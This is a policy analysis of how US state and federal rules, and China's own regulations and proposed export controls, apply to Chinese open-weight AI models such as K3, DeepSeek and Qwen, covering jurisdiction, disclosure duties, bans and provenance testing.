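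Open-weight models meet the third test most easily. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. All three laws define "deploy" broadly enough to include making a model available for others to copy, so an upload that people in Albany can download probably counts as deployment there. The case for coverage would be stronger if a bank ran the model in Manhattan, whether or not the developer knew about it. California's law has no clause on territory, but its courts would probably require some connection to the state, since they normally presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct wholly outside the state.

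### Distillation and borrowed compute

None of the three laws mentions distillation, so, as under the EU's rules, Claude's training compute would not count towards K3's total even if Moonshot did distil Claude. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025, A6453-B, also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, but the 2026 rewrite removed that clause. The old version might still not have covered Moonshot, because it also set a minimum for a developer's total spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this minimum with the revenue test. To use the distillation clause, New York would also have had to prove the distillation without Moonshot's records.

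A model's compute total includes the original training run and any later training. In California and New York, however, a company is a frontier developer only if the company itself used enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose a Chinese lab trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an American company adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company passed it alone, so neither seems to have any obligations for the model. The Illinois definition doesn't expressly require that the company itself used the compute, so it could be read to include compute inherited from a base model.

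Cursor's Composer 2.5 is probably far too small to raise this problem. Companies that only host a model or build applications on it are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### If a covered developer ignores the law

Suppose Alibaba releases a model above the threshold in 2028, publishes no framework and hires no auditor. The Illinois attorney general could sue, but an Illinois court first needs personal jurisdiction, meaning constitutional authority over the defendant. For a company based outside the state, the court generally has this authority only if the company deliberately did business in Illinois and the claim relates to that business.

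In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts could not hear an injured worker's case against the English maker of a metal-shearing machine. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey specifically. A developer that posts weights for the whole world could make a similar argument. That argument would be much harder to make for a developer that bills Illinois customers for an API or signs licence agreements with Illinois hosts, so Moonshot would be easier to sue in a state where it has such agreements.

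The state must then deliver the legal papers. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention but objects to delivery by post, so the papers normally go through its Ministry of Justice. That can take many months, and the ministry can refuse if it thinks delivery would harm China's sovereignty or security. A state can avoid this process if its law allows it to serve the developer through an American subsidiary, as the Supreme Court held in *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), a case involving a German carmaker. This would help against Alibaba, but not against a developer with no American subsidiary. New York and Illinois require large developers to name contact people, but unlike the EU they don't require a foreign company to appoint a local representative.

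If the company never appears in court, the court can rule against it by default. The attorney general could then try to collect from its American bank accounts or from money that American customers owe it. Chinese courts are very unlikely to enforce an American state's fine, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines.

The fines are also small for a company the size of Alibaba, which could pay a first fine of $1 million and still keep its records closed. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to deploy a model in the state without filing the required statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus unpaid fees. None of the three laws expressly lets a state agency recall a model, a power the European Commission has.

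Publicity may work better, because both states will publish lists of the large developers that have filed statements, and a hospital choosing a model could see that a company was missing. The hospital could infer little from the absence of a company below the thresholds, since such a company has nothing to file.

### The federal position

As of October 2026, no federal statute required an AI developer to undergo an independent safety audit. American developers' testing agreements with CAISI were voluntary.

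The closest thing to a federal audit commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". No Chinese developer signed, so if the signatories keep their word, the accord widens the gap between what outsiders may learn about Claude and about K3.

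Congress had not overridden the state laws by then. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois also lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime requires independent audits.

A federal law that only cancelled the state laws would free American developers from duties that no Chinese developer currently has. A federal law that imposed its own duties could reach foreign companies more easily. In *Nicastro*, only the company's dealings with New Jersey counted. When a claim arises under federal law, a federal court can often consider a foreign company's dealings with the whole United States, provided no single state's courts have jurisdiction over it. A Chinese developer with a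 few paying customers in each of 30 states would find it much harder to argue that it had not targeted the country than that it had not targeted any one state.

### Proposed repairs

California must review its thresholds every year, and its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the thresholds may not keep pace with new training methods. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would probably cover K3, but it would also cover many more American developers, and a company that doesn't publish its token count could still deny being covered.

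*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an overview of ways to decide which models to regulate, lists capability as one alternative. A state could cover any model that scores above a set threshold in tests of hacking or biology. This suits open-weight models because a state laboratory could test them itself. The strongest objection is that a developer wouldn't know whether the law applied until it had finished training, although its duties begin at or before release. The threshold would also be arbitrary. A threshold of 30% on ExploitBench would cover K3, but 40% would not. As models improve, either threshold would soon cover small American companies that the states meant to exempt.

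A threshold based on the number of users would cover the models that most people in a state rely on, regardless of training cost. It would work for DeepSeek's app and for paid APIs, whose operators can count accounts. But nobody can count the users of a downloaded model, and the number of users is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since one attacker with one copy may be able to cause a catastrophe.

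The third proposal would attach the duties to sales in the state by forbidding companies to sell access to a powerful model there unless its developer had published a safety framework and passed an audit. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court left in place a similar California law, which bans the sale of pork from closely confined pigs wherever they were raised. A state would have to apply the rule to models from every country. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law against companies doing business with Burma because it interfered with federal sanctions policy.

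A sales rule would largely avoid the problems of establishing jurisdiction and collecting penalties, because the seller is often an American company with American assets. The strongest objection is that the seller doesn't have the developer's records. A cloud company in Chicago could not produce Moonshot's safety framework if Moonshot had never written one, so the disclosure duty would in practice ban the sale of K3. Anyone with enough hardware could still download the model for free.

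## Duties and bans aimed at hosts, distributors and users

Most American proposals on Chinese models target the companies that distribute, host or use them, such as Amazon, Apple and Airbnb, because American regulators can reach those companies more easily than they can reach Moonshot. These companies can't supply the developer's records, but they can test a model, stop selling it or tell their customers about it.

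### Five places to apply a rule

Most open-weight models reach the public through a repository, usually Hugging Face. A government could require the repository to verify who uploads a model, label the developer's country or remove the model. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the past year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post summarising a congressional report. Removing them would disrupt many users but would not recover copies already downloaded. K3's licence lets anyone who has the model post it elsewhere, and Alibaba runs its own repository, ModelScope, in China. Labelling would be less disruptive, but its accuracy would depend on what the uploader declared.

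Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face was already an American company, so the purchase gives Washington no new jurisdiction. But Nvidia has more to lose than Hugging Face did, because it needs government licences to sell advanced chips to China, so officials could press it to restrict Chinese models without passing any law. Nvidia probably wants those models to stay available, since everyone who runs K3 needs chips, though it also makes Nemotron, which competes with them.

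A government could require cloud hosts to test a model before selling access to it, check who their customers are, keep logs and report misuse. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Z.ai offers its models through American clouds such as Amazon Web Services. Requiring these hosts to keep logs and report misuse would produce information that Z.ai doesn't have. Customers could avoid the rule by running the model themselves or renting it from a host abroad. Few would run a model as large as K3 themselves, but a small Qwen model runs on an office computer.

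Apple and Google can remove DeepSeek's own chatbot app from their stores in a given country, which stops most new installations. People who already have the app can keep it, and everyone else can use DeepSeek's website. Removal also doesn't affect other companies' apps that use DeepSeek's weights through a host.

A government could require businesses to disclose which AI models they use, or bar them from using Chinese models for sensitive tasks. Businesses can comply only if they know which models their software uses. An airline may not know, for example, if it buys its booking assistant from a supplier that bought the model from another company.

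The government has the most freedom as a buyer, since it can set conditions on its own contracts. It could refuse to buy any product, foreign or American, unless the developer handed over the kind of technical file that the EU requires. The American orders described below instead exclude DeepSeek, which protects agencies from its products but provides no new information about them. Purchasing rules also don't affect private use, except where a contractor finds it easier to drop a model everywhere than to keep separate systems for government work.

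### Making business users disclose

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a disclosure rule for businesses that use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making American companies disclose this use on their websites (Reuters, 18 November, carried by NDTV). Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

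An Airbnb guest could then learn that the customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, but not whether Airbnb had tested the model or where the guest's messages went. Both matter more to the guest than the developer's nationality.

Reuters called the plan a "name and shame" campaign, and that purpose could make it harder to defend in court. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule on minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court held that this part violated companies' freedom of speech by requiring them to state on their websites that certain products had not been found to be "conflict free". A plain list of models is more neutral, but a judge might be less sympathetic if officials had said they meant to embarrass companies.

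Congress has learned more by asking companies directly. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (the select committee on China), wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them and about their contact with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). DoorDash received a similar letter in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, and the chairmen published their findings on 20 November.

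According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, so nobody could have discovered their use of the models from payment records.

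DoorDash's answer also shows how hard it would be to write a useful disclosure rule. A list of 25 model families would be accurate, but a customer would learn almost nothing from it. Limiting the rule to models that customers interact with directly would make the disclosure easier to read, but would not cover a model that processes customer records in the background.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials" and a standard for recording where models come from. A bill of materials is a list of a product's components that each supplier passes on to the next buyer. It would help a hospital more than a notice on a website, because the hospital could check the list before signing a contract. The list's accuracy depends on every company in the chain being honest.

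Without such a duty, buyers may not learn which model a product is built on. Anysphere released Composer 2 under its own name in March 2026 and claimed that it performed comparably to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The public learned that Anysphere had built it on Moonshot's Kimi model only after an independent developer identified the base. A bank that reviewed Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, before then would have had no reason to ask about Kimi.

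### Finding a model's ancestry

If a company doesn't declare its base model, investigators usually start with the files that come with the weights, as people did with Rakuten AI 3.0. The configuration file gives the number and size of the network's layers, and the tokenizer file lists the fragments the model splits text into. A match is a good reason to investigate further, but it is weak proof that one model was built from the other. For example, Kimi K2's configuration looks like DeepSeek V3's because Moonshot reused most of the architecture, but Moonshot trained its own weights.

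The weights are much better evidence. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that start from different ones end up with weights that hardly correlate. For two unrelated lists of n random numbers, the cosine similarity (a measure that is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated) is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.0003 for a block of ten million weights. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so the similarity between a derivative and its base stays close to 1.

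Someone who wants to hide the connection between two models can reorder the units inside one of them and adjust it so that it behaves exactly as before, but a direct comparison of the weights finds no match. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models began from independent random numbers. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair, including pairs in which one model had received a lot of further training. The paper also presents a separate test, designed to withstand deliberate disguise, that matches up the units in the two models.

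These tests require the weights of both models, and Anysphere did not publish Composer 2's. Outsiders who can only send questions to the models have to compare their answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested more than 600 models this way, checking whether two models agreed more often than unrelated models do. Their method found 80 to 90% of the derivatives, and 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. That is accurate enough to decide whom to investigate, but a regulator that published every match would wrongly accuse five to ten of every hundred companies it named. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, and a commercial product's filters and hidden instructions would make the comparison harder.

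The weight tests also can't link Kimi to a model like Inkling, which was trained on Kimi's answers but not built from its weights. Policymakers have to choose whether a disclosure rule should cover such a model. If it does, investigators will need the company's training records.

A disclosure duty would work best with a right of inspection. An inspector who could compare Composer 2's weights with Kimi's on Anysphere's premises could probably determine in a day whether Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and Anysphere would not have to publish anything.

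### Making hosts guarantee a model's security

One idea from July 2026 would make hosts guarantee the security of the Chinese models they sell. A host can reasonably promise that it runs the file Moonshot published, that prompts stay on American servers and that its own software is up to date. But it can't honestly promise that the weights contain no backdoor, because no known test can rule one out.

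A guarantee that covered backdoors would work like insurance, with the host paying for any damage and raising its price to match. Suppose a host expects a 1% chance each year of a $100 million claim and sells a trillion output tokens a year. It would have to add about $1 per million tokens:

0.01 × $100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.

These figures are invented, but they show that the cost would affect cheaper models most. K3, which sells for $15 per million output tokens, would cost about 7% more, while DeepSeek V4, which sells for 87 cents, would cost more than twice as much. A small host might not be able to offer either model, since one claim could bankrupt it.

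The guarantee would give hosts a good reason to test models and install filters. It would also push larger customers to run the weights themselves, in which case no host is liable and nobody else keeps logs. A guarantee limited to what a host controls would avoid most of these problems and make just as much sense for American open-weight models.

### Bans on the app and bans on the weights

DeepSeek's app sends prompts to China, but a copy of the weights on an American company's servers doesn't do so by itself, because a file of numbers can't open a network connection. A model given email or web access can send data out, but the company can block or monitor that traffic. Protecting data is therefore a strong reason to ban the app but a much weaker reason to ban the weights.

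The measures so far differ mainly in which of the two they cover.

| Measure | Legal basis | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | EU data protection law | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | Urgent order, issued while the regulator investigated |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Personal data law | New downloads of the app | Ended in April 2025 |
| Berlin data protection commissioner, June 2025 | EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act | The app in Apple's and Google's German stores | Left to Apple and Google to decide |
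| US federal, military and state device bans, from January 2025 | Agencies' control over their own systems; governors' orders | DeepSeek on official devices | Overtaken by broader orders at federal level |
| US supply-chain orders, 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Government purchases and systems | In force |
| No Adversarial AI Act, June 2025 | Would be a new statute | AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in federal agencies | Introduced |
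| Entity List | Export control law | Sales of American technology to a listed company | Z.ai listed; DeepSeek not listed as of October 2026 |

The three foreign regulators all acted against the app. Italy's did so after DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea got DeepSeek to change its practices after its privacy regulator found that the company had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without proper consent. Downloads there resumed after a suspension of about two months. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries separately blocked the service on their own computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In Germany, the Berlin commissioner could not easily enforce an order in China, so she reported the app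 to Apple and Google as illegal content. The companies had to review her notice but were not automatically required to remove the app.

The regulators' actions did not stop a company in Milan or Seoul from running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, and they had no privacy reason to stop it.

In the United States, individual agencies acted first. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, as did Texas and Virginia. These blocks worked mainly against the app and website. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reports that, according to a Transportation Department official, the department at first had trouble blocking all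 of the service's web addresses. Such a network block wouldn't detect DeepSeek's weights inside a vendor's product.

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further, ordering civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order took effect on 24 July and appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the underlying letter to 26 June. Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in government work, and report any use they find within three business days.

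Agencies can ask for an exception, and DHS will review the order every year. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) says requests were due within 60 days of the order, which would have put the deadline in September, before the public notice appeared. Separate orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence cover military and intelligence purchases. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is broader because it includes products built with DeepSeek.

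The reasons DHS gives don't match that breadth very well. It cites servers in China, the personal data DeepSeek collects when users open accounts, the sensitive prompts officials might type, and flaws in the iPhone app. All of these concern DeepSeek's own services. An agency that ran the weights on its own servers would avoid these problems but would still have to remove the model. Other problems, such as the insecure code in CrowdStrike's tests, may be good reasons to keep the weights out of government systems too, but the concern about data is not.

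The order also covers only DeepSeek, so it would not stop an agency from using Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, which one government website used. The House chairmen want to extend the restrictions to other Chinese developers and to stop grant recipients from buying Chinese models with federal cybersecurity money, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar introduced in June 2025 with Raja Krishnamoorthi, the select committee's senior Democrat, would do much of this. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*, it would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries and require the government to keep a list of such systems. Agencies could get exceptions, without which the ban would also stop CAISI from testing Chinese models. Moolenaar was still recommending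 a general federal ban in November 2026, so the bill had presumably not become law by then.

### What blacklisting would do

An Entity List designation restricts what a company can buy. American suppliers need a licence to send it controlled technology, and the Commerce Department normally refuses to grant one, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The designation doesn't prohibit Americans from downloading the company's models.

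Z.ai's case shows that a listing has little effect on a model's users. American clouds were offering the company's models after it had been listed. A listing may slow its next model by making chips harder to get, but that does not affect the existing GLM-5.2.

In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese developer of open-weight models over the distillation allegations.

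Financial sanctions would have more effect on hosts. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have officials consider using both the Entity List and the president's emergency economic powers against companies that copy American models. The government could use the emergency powers to block the agreements with Moonshot that K3's licence requires of large hosts. Sanctions would have less effect on hosts of GLM-5.2, which need no agreement with Z.ai. Moonshot could also avoid the problem for later models by returning to a permissive licence.

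The Commerce Department has also considered acting directly against Chinese models in American supply chains. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites an Axios report that the department circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025, but that officials blocked them for fear of harming innovation. After K3's launch, some officials wanted to revive the effort.

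An older export rule has not been repealed, although the department said in 2025 that it would not enforce it. The rule extends American export controls to the weights of advanced closed models trained on American chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq points out that the department could resume enforcement without notice. The rule might then apply to a closed Qwen model, but it was not written for weights that anyone can download.

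### Whether the arguments support a general ban

The chairmen argue mainly against dependence on Chinese models. In their foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they compare the models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models would be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products.

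That is true of finding the models, but replacing them seems easier. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to another model almost immediately, and that the hardest case would take up to six months. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer withdraws support or changes its terms. Companies depend on the developer mainly for future versions, which it could stop releasing openly or Beijing could restrict. A company that had built its products around cheap successors to Kimi would then face higher costs, but it would have time to adjust. This risk is a better reason to keep a second supplier than to impose a ban.

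There is little evidence of hidden behaviour. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" because it warns of dangers that ordinary tests may miss but gives little detail about them. The concern is legitimate, but it applies to American models too, and users can limit the damage. DoorDash says it checks model files against their hashes and treats everything the model produces as untrusted. A company that let a Chinese model run unsupervised on its internal network would take a much greater risk with the same weights.

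The concern about user data going to China supports action against the developers' own apps and APIs. The committees accept that running the weights in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Airbnb runs Qwen this way.

Lost revenue for American developers is the least convincing reason to ban Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren also reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, so a start-up that spends $10,000 a month on Chinese models could face a bill of up to $300,000 for the same volume. It would probably cut its use or switch to a cheaper American model, so OpenAI and Anthropic would gain much less than the token figures suggest, and their customers would pay for that gain. Critics mentioned in Uko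 (2026), *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, say that a ban would encourage monopolies, and they have a point.

A general ban would also be hard to enforce against the people security officials worry about most. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial companies. According to the House foreword, public reports say that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Someone already willing to break into banks would ignore a ban by Congress, but a security team at an American bank would obey it and might lose a tool that it used to look for the same weaknesses.

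In July the committees said they were examining whether American strategy forces companies and cyber defenders to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and capable Chinese ones, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Only approved institutions could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 after June, so a ban on Chinese models would leave other defenders with fewer options until a good American open-weight model was available. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the committees had reviewed. Uren calls the committees' recommendation to fund American open-weight models "great", and it would do more than a ban to reduce dependence on Chinese models and strengthen cyber defence.

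An outright ban on freely available models could also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security consider purchasing rules and published security findings more workable.

A ban limited to sensitive functions, such as controlling a power grid, is much easier to defend, because a hidden fault there could do great harm and the operator can afford a more expensive model. The House chairmen propose such a ban for critical infrastructure. To obey it, a power company would have to know which model is inside each product it buys, so the ban would first need the bill of materials and a way to check that suppliers had filled it in truthfully.

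## What China requires of its own developers

Chinese regulators can demand records from Moonshot that no American agency can get. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must tell inspectors on request where its training data came from, how much there was and how its algorithms work. Regulators can therefore get much of the information that doesn't come with a download of K3. But they have no duty to share it, and the government wrote most of these rules to control what people in China read rather than what a model's weights can do abroad.

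The last two rows of the table come from an export announcement of October 2026.

| Rule | Binding? | Covers weights released abroad? | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment of public AI services (2023) | Yes | No, only services for the public in mainland China | Names of registered services, but not the assessments |
| Content labelling (September 2025) | Yes | No, only services in China | Users can see some of the labels |
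| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | No | Discusses open models but imposes no duties | Produces none |
| Standards for releasing open models | Still in drafting | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Registration of technology exports (October 2026) | Yes | Yes, if the model is on the proposed list | Known only from companies and state media |
| Revised export catalogue | Still a proposal in early December 2026 | Yes, with easier licensing for open-source release | Licensing decisions under the current catalogue are not |

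### Rules for services inside China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires a security assessment and registration before launch for any service that can influence public opinion, which in practice means almost every public chatbot. A 2024 document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

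The 31 risks start with threats to state power and "core socialist values", then cover discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. They barely cover the abilities that CAISI and UK AISI test, such as writing exploits. The company also tests the service as a whole, including its keyword filters, so a pass is weak evidence of how the model behaves when someone runs the weights without those filters.

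These rules don't cover a developer that uploads weights but offers no public service in mainland China. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all run chatbots there, so Chinese officials probably have test results for models that foreign users know only from the downloaded weights.

China's labelling rules require services to mark AI-generated content with visible notices and hidden data in the file. The service's software adds these labels, not the model. An American host that runs K3 has no duty under Chinese law to add them.

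TC260 and China's national cyber emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It covers dangers that the content rules mostly leave out, including loss of human control over AI and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that faults in an open model can spread to the models built on it, and that criminals can retrain open models. The framework is non-binding guidance.

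The planned standards for open models could turn some of this guidance into specific steps for developers to take before releasing a model. Most Chinese national standards are voluntary unless a law or regulator makes them compulsory, so the planned ones may not bind anyone. More broadly, China's top economic planning agency said in early November that it was accelerating new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg.

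### Announcement 48

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm note dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal.

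The announcement also imposes a duty that took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register the export with the Ministry of Commerce. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It also covers exports that were already under way. The ministry leaves exporters to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to its answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

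The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that registration is not a licence, and that having to register a technology does not make it restricted. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement, and thinks the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

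The licence requirement for a change of owner seems to be a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and a Chinese security review later forced the companies to undo the deal. According to ChinaTalk, such a deal would need an export licence under the new catalogue, even if the company had moved abroad.

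The draft would ban the export of six of the 23 AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists them. The main cyber ban covers AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if it meets performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another ban covers high-performance AI agents for use in such sensitive settings. Exporters would need a licence for some chip designs, software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI accelerators, and AI tools that help find software flaws and meet certain benchmarks.

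For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of any model that meets one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the figure that California also uses;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it has reached a "global leading level", meaning that it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture, important checkpoints (versions saved during training) and methods for making training or use more efficient.

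The third test is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, the ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft names no official ranking. Read literally, the test would restrict a small model for ranking tenth on a safety leaderboard.

The draft would also ban the export of models offered as services after being trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", the next category down. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this can apply even if the data never leaves China, because the weights embody what the model learned from it. A model trained on important data would not need a licence under this rule if that data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it met some further conditions, or if the data was lawfully available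 to the public. The Straits Times describes the data rule and the size test as a single requirement, but both law firms treat them as separate. If the firms are right, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence whatever data it was trained on.

Two exclusions narrow the controls considerably. The controls do not cover AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, nor do they cover selling access to a restricted model through an API, website or app. For restricted technology that a company wants to release as open source, the ministry proposes an automatic licence. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". The proposal does not extend automatic licensing to banned technologies.

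### What the draft would mean for K3's successor

K3 meets the size test with 2.8 trillion parameters, but its weights are outside the controls because they have been public since July. The draft would still cover Moonshot's unpublished code and checkpoints for K3.

Suppose Moonshot's next large model has 5 trillion parameters, the lower end of the range Alibaba has announced for its own future models. If it used the same share of them for each token as K3 does, about 186 billion would be active. Training on 45 trillion tokens, the figure reported for Inkling, would then take

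6 × 1.86 × 10^11 × 4.5 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations.

The model's compute is half the threshold, but it would need a licence because of its size alone. Moonshot could instead build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. If that model performed as well as K3, which came first on a web-coding leaderboard, it might still meet the third test.

What Moonshot would have to do depends on how it takes the model abroad.

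| Moonshot's plan | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Put a lightweight version on phones or laptops abroad | Outside the controls, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail |
| Run the model on its own servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Give the weights to a foreign host under contract | Licence |
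| Post the weights as open source | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |

The last two rows could overlap. K3's licence fails the EU's open-source test because large hosts must sign a separate agreement. If the Chinese ministry defined open source as strictly as the European Commission does, a successor with the same licence would not qualify for automatic approval. The ministry probably intends a looser definition, since Chinese officials already call K3 open source, but the final text would have to define the term.

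Moonshot sold access to K3 before it posted the weights. If it did the same with the successor, it would need no licence to sell access. The ministry would have to act before Moonshot posted the weights, because once online they would count as public technology.

The public might never learn that a licence was refused. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a 2025 law firm note, explains that under the current catalogue a company applies to its provincial commerce department, and nobody can look up the outcome. From abroad, a refusal would look the same as a business decision to keep the model closed.

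If the successor met the thresholds in the cyber ban, it could not receive automatic approval. K3 completed no exploits in the government tests, but a more capable model might. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a general-purpose model that can write malicious code among many other things. A cautious company would want its model to be clearly below the thresholds.

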